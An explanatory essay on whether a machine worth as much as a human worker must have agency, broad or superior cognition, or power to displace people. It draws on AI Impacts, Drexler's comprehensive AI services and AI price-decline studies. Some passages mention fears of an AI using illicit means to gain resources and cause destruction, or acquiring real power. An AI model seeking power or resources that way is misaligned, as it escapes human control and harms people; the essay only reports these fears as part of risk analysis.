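# Does a Machine Worth as Much as a Human Worker Have the Traits People Fear in Advanced AI?

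## The claim and its terms

"Human-level AI" is the usual name for artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a human can. Economists, forecasters and people worried about the dangers of AI all use the term, but they often have different machines in mind. One is a machine that does a person's job for a person's wage. Another is a machine with a broad and superior mind that acts on its own, pushes people out of work and shapes the future. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, briefly argues that building the first does not necessarily mean building the second, using a microscope as its example.

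AI Impacts is a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveys AI researchers about the field's future. It published the page in January 2014 and last updated it in August 2022, with the aim of working out what "human-level" should mean. Most of the page consists of difficult cases. In one, AI replaces every hairdresser, and the haircuts are slightly worse but far cheaper. If that does not count as human-level, machines could replace every worker without reaching human level. But if it does, many existing machines might have to count too, because buyers already prefer what they make to what a human would make, and AI Impacts did not want to call those machines human-level. In another case, a few diners insist on a human waiter. Their preference would make little difference, so a machine should not have to beat humans at every economically useful skill to count as human-level.

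One candidate definition was "competitive with a human": the machine is better than people at some things, worse at others, and comparable overall. AI Impacts rejected this definition in a passage from a September 2014 post. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote the post for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group working through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Grace thought that people avoid this definition because it is hard to make meaningful. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a human, and in that sense a microscope might be "super-human". Yet she saw no reason why a machine equal in value to a human should have the traits that interest people in this debate: agency, superior cognitive abilities, and a tendency to drive humans out of work and shape the future. She therefore preferred to talk about AI that is at least as good as a human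 at each mental skill, but she warned that predictions about such an AI may start to come true before any machine technically meets the definition.

Grace made the claim in a few sentences within a discussion of definitions and supported it with one example. She wrote only that a machine's value is no reason to expect it to have agency or to put people out of work, and she did not rule out either.

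### Some vocabulary from economics

Whether the claim is right depends partly on what it means for a machine to be "equal in value" to a person, which a few terms from economics help clarify.

A *substitute* is an input that can take another input's place. An electric hand dryer is a substitute for paper towels, so a café that installs one buys fewer towels. A *complement* is an input that makes another input more valuable. An oven, for example, makes a baker's time more valuable. Both terms describe how two inputs relate in a particular use, so one machine can be both. A spreadsheet program is a substitute for a clerk who adds up columns and a complement to the accountant who decides what the totals mean.

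The *marginal value* of an input is the increase in total output from adding one more unit of it while holding the other inputs fixed. Suppose a pizzeria can make 60 pizzas a night with one oven, 100 with two and 110 with three. The marginal value of the third oven is 10 pizzas, even though the three ovens average more than 36 each. Cooks and ovens are complements if adding one raises the marginal value of the other. With another cook, for example, the third oven might add 30 pizzas instead of 10. An owner deciding whether to buy the third oven, and how much to pay for it, should use its marginal value rather than the average.

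Substitution also comes in degrees. The *elasticity of substitution* is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose a biscuit factory uses both butter and margarine, and butter becomes 1% more expensive relative to margarine. If the factory responds by raising its ratio of margarine to butter by 3%, the elasticity is 3. As a formula, for small changes:

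elasticity = (% change in margarine ÷ butter) / (% change in butter price ÷ margarine price)

When the elasticity is zero, the ratio of the two inputs stays the same whatever their prices. For example, a courier firm that needs exactly one driver for each van will still need one however cheap vans become. When the elasticity is above 1, the firm buys so much more of the input that has become relatively cheaper that this input's share of spending on the two rises. When the elasticity is below 1, that share falls.

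### Three readings of "worth as much as a human"

*Economic substitutability* is the degree to which a machine can replace a person in production at no greater cost. People who say that a machine is "worth as much as a human" may mean this or something much weaker. The phrase has three distinct readings.

*Equal price* is the weakest reading. It means that someone pays as much for the machine as for a worker, whatever the machine does. Both amounts must cover the same period, so a machine that costs $300,000 and lasts ten years counts as $30,000 a year, before upkeep, and is compared with a yearly salary. The microscope is an example of equal price.

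*Job replacement* is the middle reading, in which an employer can have the machine do one particular job instead of a person at no greater cost. An automatic ticket barrier meets this standard for checking tickets at a station gate. The hairdressing machine also meets it if the salon's customers accept the haircuts.

*General replacement* is the strongest term. It means that machines can do nearly all paid work at or below human cost. "Nearly" allows for a few jobs, such as waiting tables, that people keep because customers prefer them to machines.

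For any job *j*, let *w*(*j*) be the cost of a worker and *c*(*j*) the cost of having machines do the same job to a standard the employer accepts. Job replacement means that *c*(*j*) ≤ *w*(*j*) for one job. General replacement means that this holds for almost every job in the economy. Equal price means only that a machine's price equals somebody's wage, regardless of which jobs the machine can do.

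The stronger readings imply the weaker ones, as long as "worth a wage" means that an employer would be willing to pay that much for the machine, even if its price is lower. A machine that replaces a $40,000 worker may sell for $5,000, but the employer would have paid up to $40,000 rather than go without it. Getting from a weaker reading to a stronger one takes further argument.

Farm machinery shows how much the middle and strong readings can differ. In her reading-group post, Grace pointed out that almost everyone used to work in farming, so most humans have, in a sense, already lost their jobs to machines. By that measure farm machinery might have reached human level long ago, though she thought this was probably not what anyone meant by the term. Farm machinery replaced jobs on an enormous scale, but it is not a general replacement for workers, since a combine harvester can do almost none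 of the work that people are now paid for.

### General replacement in the surveys

The AI Impacts surveys contain a well-known version of the strongest reading. In the 2016 round, 352 machine-learning researchers answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on that round, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Later rounds kept that wording and told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

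This definition is stricter than general replacement. It covers every task, where general replacement covers only nearly all paid work, and it requires the machine to be better as well as cheaper. The hairdressing machine would not meet it, even if it had replaced every hairdresser in the country. Because the definition concerns feasibility, machines could meet it before any employer had replaced a worker.

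Forecasts of when machines will outperform human workers can shift by decades with small changes in wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*, which the survey called "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In a newer round, with answers from December 2024, those dates moved to 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

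That is odd, because an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. They suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The occupation question also followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and those examples may have shifted people's expectations. The forecasts are weak evidence about dates, but better evidence that even specialists do not treat "machines can do all the work" as a single idea.

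### At human cost and at any cost

All three readings involve a comparison with a wage, but "human-level AI" is often used without one. An older survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 also used the phrase "high-level machine intelligence". The questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The definition did not mention price, so a machine that cost ten billion dollars a year to run could qualify.

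AI Impacts calls a machine human-level *at any cost* if it can reproduce what a human does, however expensive or slow it is. A machine is human-level *at human cost* if it is also as cheap as a human and can work in the same situations. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, argued that people often imagine the two arriving together simply because they have not distinguished them. She thought the first kind could plausibly come years before the second and should arguably be much less exciting economically.

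AI Impacts concluded that it could not infer much about how many years it would take for the cost of running an early system to fall to a human wage, even assuming hardware keeps getting cheaper. It judged that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human does, which suggests a short delay. But some applications cost more, and an early system might also be much slower than a person.

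The distinction matters because AI Impacts ties different questions to each standard. Human cost is the relevant standard for whether AI replaces people in the labour market, whether the economy starts to grow very fast, and whether ordinary, legitimate AI development could build up into an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. The at-any-cost standard matters for how people will react to human-level AI, and for whether such an AI would use illicit means to get resources and cause destruction, which is among the most serious fears.

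### The traits

Grace's list of traits was short, and she did not define them. People still have the same worries in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September, on coming "superhuman systems" that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". That description combines several properties, and a machine could have some of them without the others.

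*Agency* combines autonomy and goal-directedness. *Autonomy* is how much a system does between one human decision and the next. *Goal-directedness* is how consistently it steers towards an outcome as circumstances change, including by routes nobody specified. A simple dishwasher has some autonomy, since it runs for an hour after someone presses a button, but little goal-directedness, since it goes through the same sequence whether or not the plates come out clean. A chess program that only advises a human player is goal-directed but has little autonomy. It steers towards a win whatever the opponent does, often by moves its programmers never thought of, but does nothing until the player asks again. The chess program is also an example of *tool AI*, which informs a person who then acts, whereas *agent AI* takes the action itself.

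*Cognitive breadth* is the range of different mental tasks one system can do competently. *Superior cognition* means doing mental tasks better than people do. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which the *Superintelligence Reading Group* quotes, includes both, because it describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Either trait can exist without the other. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while a competent office generalist has breadth without being the best at anything.

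*Displacement* is a fall in people's employment or wages because machines do the work. Job replacement, by contrast, concerns only what an employer could do with a machine. *Influence* is the power to affect what happens in society, whether the machine holds it or the people who control the machine do. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, was talking about power going to the machine when he told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power to it" as AI automates more of the economy. A company that owned the same machine might gain power too, which would be a separate worry.

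The converse question, whether a machine with the feared traits must also be worth as much as a human worker, came up as soon as Grace posted her notes. One participant in the reading group objected that the mixture of skills that makes a system dangerous is not the mixture a person has, so a machine with serious gaps relative to people could still do great harm. This participant therefore thought that checking whether a machine can do everything a person can was the wrong test. If this is right, machines that could not do any person's job might still have the feared traits. Another participant replied that broadly human capabilities are sufficient for concern, though not necessary.

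The same two questions apply to each trait. Must a machine that is worth as much as a human worker, under a stated interpretation of that phrase, have the trait? If not, is it more likely to have the trait than a machine nobody would pay a wage for?

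## What a price reveals about a machine's abilities

A firm can pay as much for a machine as for a person even if the machine can do much less. Buyers pay for results, which take some ability but not necessarily as much as a person has. Grace's microscope is an example, and simple arithmetic shows how this is possible.

### The microscope in numbers

Imagine a small laboratory that checks grain samples for insect damage. The numbers below are invented.

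| In the laboratory | Samples checked per day |
|---|---|
| One technician | 100 |
| Two technicians | 160 |
| One technician and a microscope | 160 |
| A microscope alone | 0 |

Two technicians check fewer than 200 samples because they share a bench and get in each other's way. One technician with a microscope checks 160 because damage is quicker to spot under magnification.

Suppose the laboratory already has one technician and earns $3 per sample. A second technician would add 60 samples a day, and so would a microscope, so the laboratory would pay up to $180 a day for either. The person and the machine have the same marginal value, which makes this a case of equal price. But if the first technician goes home sick, the second can still check 100 samples, while the microscope can't check any on its own.

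The price doesn't show this difference because a marginal value is one total minus another. In both cases it is 160 − 100 = 60, and both totals include the first technician's work. The subtraction gives the size of the gain but not how much of it depends on her presence.

The microscope also makes the first technician more valuable. Losing her would reduce the laboratory's output by 100 samples a day if it had no microscope, but by 160 if it had one, because the microscope is useless on its own. Adding her marginal value of 160 to the microscope's 60 gives 220, which is more than the laboratory produces. The extra 60 samples are counted twice because they need both the technician and the microscope, so they can't be credited to just one of them.

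The laboratory might well buy the microscope instead of hiring a second technician, but the first technician would still do all the checking, only faster. So a machine can make a hire unnecessary without meeting the standard for job replacement, which requires the machine to do the work itself.

A machine can therefore have the same price as a human worker at any level of ability, even none. But a machine that replaces a worker must have some ability, since it has to produce what the employer wants from that job.

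### Great ability at a low price

A cheap machine can still do a lot. Its marginal value is the most a buyer would pay for it, but competition between sellers pushes the price down towards what the machine costs to supply. Firms once paid people salaries to do arithmetic all day. A pocket calculator, which costs about as much as lunch, does the same work faster and with fewer mistakes.

The same could happen to a machine with every human ability. Suppose it costs $5 a day to run and many companies can supply copies. If one company charged the grain laboratory $180 a day, others would undercut it until the price fell to about $5. The laboratory would then keep adding machines until the next one brought in no more than $5 a day, or fewer than two extra samples. Both the price and the marginal value of a machine would then be tiny, although each copy could do everything the first one could.

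### The falling price of a fixed ability

Something similar has already happened with language models. Companies usually sell access to them by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance fell. For each of six benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), it picked a score, found the cheapest model at each date that could match it, and fitted a trend to the prices.

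A model's price does not measure its ability. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions for $0.12 per million tokens. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

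Other estimates are much lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT FutureTech research group, found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a fall of only about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What the researchers priced | Period | Yearly fall, as a factor |
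|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | Up to early 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full run of a test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, per task | The cheapest way to reach a given performance | Since 2023 | About 13 |
| Zhu | Tokens across all the models on sale, at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7 |

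The gap exists partly because the price of a token differs from the price of a finished task. *Reasoning models* write out long chains of working before they answer, so they use many more tokens. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for a total of one cent. A new model costs $2 per million tokens, a fifth as much, but uses 20,000 tokens on the same question, so the answer costs four cents, or four times as much.

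For this reason Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its per-token estimates. It also checked the cost of running whole tests with the remaining models and got fairly similar results. In the worst mismatch, the price per token fell by a factor of 400 a year and the cost of the test by a factor of 200. Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and counted all the tokens. They give that as one reason their figure is lower, along with a later starting date and almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

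Zhu's figure is lower still. Little of the gap is explained by the fact that it covers the whole market rather than only the cheapest model at each level. In the same data, the lowest prices for models above two set levels of capability fell by only 37% and 57% a year. The other studies also looked at different periods and performance levels. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then calculated how the price of a given capability changed. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. The price of a given capability fell because companies released more capable models at about the same price as old ones, so half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025. Zhu's price index did not fall from January to July 2026. The estimated overall decline also depends on how one handles errors in the capability scores and which benchmarks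 one uses. It ranges from 29% to 59% a year across Zhu's main alternatives.

It is less clear how fast the price of a finished task has fallen. Zhu could not tell whether it had fallen or risen, because the data on each model's token use came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. An Epoch AI report that Zhu cites found that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance, across models and reasoning settings, fell about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI gave the same figure in its September 2026 newsletter. Zhu's data cannot test that finding because they covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the report.

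These rates matter for the distinction between human-level AI at any cost and at human cost. AI Impacts judged that it could infer little about the delay between the two. Suppose a system can do a person's job but costs 100 times the wage. If the cost falls by the same factor every year, then

years until it costs a wage = log(100) / log(yearly factor)

The delay is under two years with a factor of 13, almost three with a factor of 5, and about nine with Zhu's factor of 1.7. These estimates are rough because the measurements come from exam-style tests rather than jobs, and Zhu warns that such a short and uneven series cannot support a forecast.

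Meanwhile, running the best available models on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning. In one case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that costs like these could be a lasting burden, since a company pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. A writer at Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. Both can be right, since a new ability may cost far more than a human worker's wage when it first appears and far less a few years later, even if the ability itself hasn't changed.

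### Why price and ability still rise together

Price is still some evidence of ability, because among language models on sale at the same time, the more capable ones tend to cost more. In the earliest period of data that Zhu used for the main index, a model one standard deviation more capable than another had a list price about 2.2 times as high. In the latest period, it was about 1.6 times as high. Excluding six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data reverses this trend, so that the price gap widens over time, but more capable models still cost more throughout.

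This comparison uses list prices, which show what sellers asked rather than how much buyers gained. Still, the pattern is easy to explain, because buyers will pay more for a model that can do more for them, and more capable models have often cost more to run.

Both reasons depend on general capability, meaning whatever makes a model good at many tasks. If a developer improves it, the model may become more valuable to buyers and also better at planning, writing code and working without help. Price and the feared traits would then rise together, even though neither guarantees the other. Similarly, children with bigger feet in a primary school tend to read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Shoe size is decent evidence of reading ability in that school, but an adult with big feet may never have learned to read.

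The microscope is like that adult. Its value comes from magnification and a person's eyes, not from general capability, so the pattern among language models doesn't apply to it. A high price is better evidence of ability when we know the machine is a language model than when it could be any machine.

Even among language models, price and capability can each change without the other. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average list price in Zhu's data rose by about 7% a year, while the average capability of the models on sale rose by almost one and a half standard deviations. Anyone who judged progress by the average price would have missed most of it. Competition can also cut prices while the technology stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues saw the price of middling scores on the science questions drop suddenly for all models taken together, but not for *open-weight* models alone. Anyone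 can download and run open-weight models, so companies have to sell them at close to cost. The researchers suspected that competition had reduced the profits of companies with private models.

Price gives some indication of ability among machines of the same kind on sale at the same time, but it is a poor guide across different years or kinds of machine.

### Defining general intelligence by economic value

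Some definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), another common name for human-level AI, use economic value as the standard. The best known comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The words "highly autonomous" would be redundant if outperforming people at that work already guaranteed a high degree of autonomy. Their inclusion suggests that OpenAI did not think economic value was enough by itself. It is only weak evidence that a machine could do such work without being highly autonomous, since charters often contain redundant wording.

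The charter's definition also leaves out cost. A system that outperformed people at most jobs but cost a thousand times their wages would fit it, although no employer would use that system. In this report's terms, the charter describes something close to general replacement, with no limit on cost.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a survey of the values behind AGI definitions, discusses two other value-based definitions. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This amounts to counting job replacements, again without a price. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months.

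Suleyman's test comes closest to measuring value directly, and it shows that profit is weak evidence of broad ability. A program that was brilliant at trading shares and could do nothing else might pass. It would need a good deal of autonomy, but only because the test requires people to hand over the money and let the AI work on its own. A million dollars of profit from a microscope factory would not show such autonomy.

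### Rating autonomy separately

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, goes further in separating these properties. It proposes "levels of AGI" that rate a system's *performance* against skilled adults and its *generality*, roughly its cognitive breadth. An "expert" system, for instance, performs at least as well as the top tenth of people with the relevant skill. *Autonomy* has its own scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works entirely by itself.

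Ability and autonomy need separate scales because a system can be expert at a task and still have little autonomy. Morris and colleagues rate Grammarly as an expert system within its narrow task, but they list revising a text with a grammar checker as an example of the lowest level of autonomy that involves AI. They expect more capable systems to make higher levels of autonomy possible, so the two should tend to rise together. But designers and users choose how much autonomy to allow, and may prefer less than the system could handle.

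Morris and colleagues had two objections to OpenAI's definition. First, some tasks that take intelligence, such as those involving artistic creativity or emotional understanding, may have no clear economic value. Second, a machine can have an ability that nobody uses, but it has to be in use to produce value. If the law reserved a job for people, for example, a machine able to do that job would earn nothing from it, however skilled it was. Lack of use is therefore another reason a very able machine might have a low economic value.

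### Is economic value the right measure?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the choice of paid work for a different reason. A definition based on economic value treats other work as less important, which is a value judgement, not a technical finding. Looking after a child takes much the same skills whether a nanny or a parent does it, but only the nanny is paid. A definition that counts only paid work may therefore credit a machine for doing the nanny's job but not for using the same skills to do the parent's.

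Aguilera Briones (2026) makes the most direct criticism in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper that compares ways of defining AGI, writing that "economic value is not a cognitive property". A system can displace a worker without matching the worker's thinking, because it is cheap and easy to run at large scale, and it can also match human thinking in an area where nobody pays for the work. Aguilera Briones accepts economic definitions for forecasting what will happen to jobs, but argues that presenting them as direct measurements of cognition requires further argument.

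He also found OpenAI's definition too vague to settle whether a particular system counts as AGI. It compares machines with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, or what it may cost. He gave the definition only partial credit for explaining its position on autonomy, and wrote that the position was implied but never stated. That is too harsh, since the charter uses the phrase "highly autonomous", though it doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be.

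It also matters which year's jobs are counted. Aguilera Briones notes that some forecasters set the threshold at automating more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. Machines could meet such a standard while people work in newer jobs, as with Grace's example of farm machinery.

Defenders of economic definitions argue that they measure what most people care about. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the science blog 4gravitons, makes this case in reply to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed was released by burning, and said researchers should study particular capabilities instead. The blogger largely agreed with her about the science, but argued that AGI still makes sense as a product.

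AGI could be a product like the word processor, but one that covers a much larger set of tasks, well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone. "Processing words" is not a single ability, since typing, correcting, copying and laying out a page are different tasks. But everyone knows what a word processor is, and it transformed secretarial work even though it couldn't do everything a secretary did and people still get paid to write. Many intellectual tasks tend to come bundled together, so one AGI product might cover a lot of them.

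This defence is a good reason to use economic definitions when asking what will happen to jobs. It does not answer Aguilera Briones, because the blogger does not claim that such a product would have general intelligence. The defence supports Grace's point for ordinary job replacement, since a word processor can take over much of a typist's work without having anything like a typist's mind.

It supports her less well for general replacement. Machines that did nearly all paid work would need to produce the results that employers now get from engineers, nurses and managers, so we could presumably infer something about their abilities from their economic value. But many different machines could share that work, each as narrow as a word processor.

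## Whether replacing a worker takes a broad or superior mind

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and an employer can replace a worker only if something else does all of them. The receptionist at a dental practice books appointments, takes payments, reassures nervous patients and notices when someone in the waiting room looks ill. A booking program may handle appointments better than she does, but the practice still needs her for the rest. Whether replacing a worker takes a broad mind, or one superior to a person's, depends on how the tasks fit together and how many machines share them.

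### Why the weakest task matters

Suppose a job takes 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A machine gets each step right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of each other and nobody corrects them, the chance that it completes the whole job is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To complete 95% of jobs, the machine would have to get about 99.7% of steps right. A machine can therefore look almost perfect on every task and still be a poor replacement for the person who does them all.

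The two conditions make a big difference. If a supervisor catches and repairs half of the mistakes, the 95% machine effectively gets 97.5% of steps right and completes 60% of jobs. Mistakes may also cluster. A machine that does 95% of jobs perfectly and gets every step wrong in the other 5% still averages 95% of steps right, but it completes 95% of jobs instead of 36%.

Some AI models can correct their own mistakes. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had models from 2025 work in customer support for a simulated online computer-parts shop. One customer asked about graphics cards from the brand "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database stored as one word. Several models searched for the two-word name, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as odd and tried other searches.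 But the best model in the study, GPT-5.2, still failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. Newer models may well do better.

Economists have a standard model of work in which one bad step spoils the rest. Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each task has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and the qualities multiply:

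value of output = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *B* is the value of the output if every task goes perfectly. The task qualities are multiplied, so a zero on any task makes the whole product worthless, whereas if they were added, a badly done task would reduce the value only by its own share. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, thinks most real work works this way, and gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

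In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. For example, a manager might split an eight-hour day between scheduling and clients, where the quality of each task is the hours she spends on it divided by ten. A machine could do either task at a quality of 0.3.

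| Who does the work | Scheduling | Clients | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager does both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| The machine schedules, the manager sees clients | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| The machine does both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Handing the schedule to the machine raises output by half, even though the machine is worse at scheduling than the manager was. So a machine can be worth using without superior abilities, but it must be much better to replace the manager completely. Before the firm automated anything, a machine with a quality of just over 0.2 would have been an improvement on either task. Once the manager spends all day with clients, a machine would need a quality above 0.8 to improve on her there.

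Gans and Goldfarb conclude that it is a mistake to judge automation one task at a time, because automating one task changes what a firm gains from automating the next. A firm may do best to automate several tasks together, so adoption can jump even if machines improve smoothly. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, since the tasks left to people then limit the value of everything else. By their reasoning, popular indices of a job's "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk for each task, overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other.

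The table leaves out wages. An employer might accept a product of 0.09 if the machine were cheap enough, just as customers might accept slightly worse haircuts. But if quality matters, the employer may still need a full-time worker for the last tenth of a job, even if a machine can do the rest.

### Three ways to cover a whole job

The dental practice could replace its receptionist with one broad system, many narrow ones, or one narrow system and a change in how the practice works.

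One broad system would be a single AI model that answered the phone, kept the diary, chased unpaid bills and recognised when a caller was frightened. It would need at least as much cognitive breadth as the job requires.

Alternatively, the practice could buy a separate program for each task. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a version of this idea for the whole economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), he objected that people who write about very advanced AI usually picture a single mind pursuing goals, although real AI systems are products that provide services. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. Drexler argued that services could eventually cover every task, including developing new services,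 and he called the result "comprehensive AI services". In an earlier talk, transcribed in Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" replaces "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The services would be general as a collection, even if no single service were.

Somebody still has to decide which service to use and what to do when two of them conflict. When a patient rings in pain and also owes the practice money, neither the booking program nor the billing program can determine which matters more. If the dentist decides, the dentist has taken over part of the receptionist's job. If another program decides, it may need much of the breadth that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler expected that developers could break even high-level design and planning into distinct subtasks. That is more plausible for designing a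 bridge, where engineers already divide the work this way, than for running a front desk, where problems are hard to predict.

A narrow service may also need broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is translation. A system that translates novels has to know something about cooking, law, sailing and grief, but it could still be narrow, because cognitive breadth depends on the range of tasks a system does. This doesn't settle how easily someone could turn its knowledge to other uses. Large language models learned from broad collections of text and turned out to be useful for far more than translation.

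The remaining option is to change the work so that a narrow machine can do it. Goldfarb, Gans and Agarwal, in *Automation versus augmentation*, give the example of Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century undertaker. He found out that a telephone operator, the wife of a rival undertaker, was sending his callers to her husband, so he set out to eliminate operators. An operator had to understand speech, remember who was who and deal with confused callers. Strowger's automatic switch could do none of these things, but it could replace her because callers entered the number themselves, which left only the mechanical task of connecting the line. Barcodes similarly removed the need for supermarket cashiers to recognise products and look up their prices.

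Employers can replace workers without a single broad system. Reorganising work has probably replaced more workers than anything resembling a mind has, but somebody has to redesign each job separately, and some jobs are hard to redesign. Replacing workers generally would take machines for nearly every kind of work, including newly invented work. Drexler argues that AI services would develop the new services too. The breadth would then exist in the whole collection of services and the process that adds to it, rather than in any one machine.

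### One general model or many specialised ones

Employers may get a broad model even if they don't need one, because it could be the cheapest option. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and can do any office task, while a specialised model costs $10 million and can do one. Covering 20 tasks with specialised models would cost $200 million, but covering 1,000 would cost $10 billion. The general model would be cheaper to train if there were more than 100 tasks to cover.

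Training one model for everything can also help because what it learns on one task may improve its work on another. Learning to follow an argument in a legal document might help it follow one in a medical report. Specialised models trained separately would each have to learn that skill.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI improvements spread across work, using more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks. Performance mostly rose gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps in small groups of them. Skill transfer would produce this pattern, but so could training each new model on many kinds of work. The study covers only tasks that language models can address, so its results don't establish whether physical skills would rise along with the others.

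Unusual cases are another reason to prefer a general model. In the simulated shop, Ritchie and colleagues asked GPT-5 which support tickets staff should reclassify as returns. One customer wanted a refund because a child had used the customer's card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. GPT-5 found the ticket but did not flag it. It needed to infer that the customer had the goods and would have to send them back. Each such case is rare, but an ordinary job includes many different ones, and listing them all in advance for a narrow program would be hard.

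The main arguments for specialisation are lower running costs and easier control. If a smaller, specialised model saves one cent each time it runs, it earns back its $10 million after a billion runs. A company that sorts several billion emails a year might pay for such a model, but one that writes 50 tenders a year would not. A specialised system is also easier to test because there are fewer things it might do.

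Drexler thought the best way for developers to build broad capabilities was to combine focused ones. His argument becomes stronger if AI can do much of the development. If the cost of making a specialised model fell from $10 million to $10,000, the general model in the example would be cheaper only for more than 100,000 tasks. But large language models have made it attractive to use a general model instead, since a developer can often get a new service by giving instructions to one that already exists. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later post that brings such models into Drexler's scheme, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That description can fit a thousand separate programs or a thousand copies of one broad model, but only the separate programs would each be narrow.

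### Uneven skills and superior cognition

In her 2015 post on human-level AI and human cost, Grace argued that a machine able to do everything a person can would be far better than people at many things. If an AI's skills develop independently at different rates, some will be well past human level by the time the last one reaches it. Her example is that a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic from the start, because computers already were.

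Suppose a machine has five skills, each scored so that a typical person gets 100. Its weakest skill scores 40, so its developers have to improve that skill 2.5-fold to reach 100. If the other skills improve by the same factor, they end up as follows.

| Skill | Score now | Score when the weakest reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 40 | 100 |
| Second weakest | 90 | 225 |
| Middle | 150 | 375 |
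| Second strongest | 300 | 750 |
| Strongest | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The example assumes more than Grace did. Skills need not improve by the same factor, and developers might concentrate on the weakest skill because it limits sales. Some skills also have a ceiling, such as transcription, which can't be more than 100% accurate. Multiples are also harder to define for a skill like tact than for arithmetic, where working ten times as fast as a person has a clear meaning.

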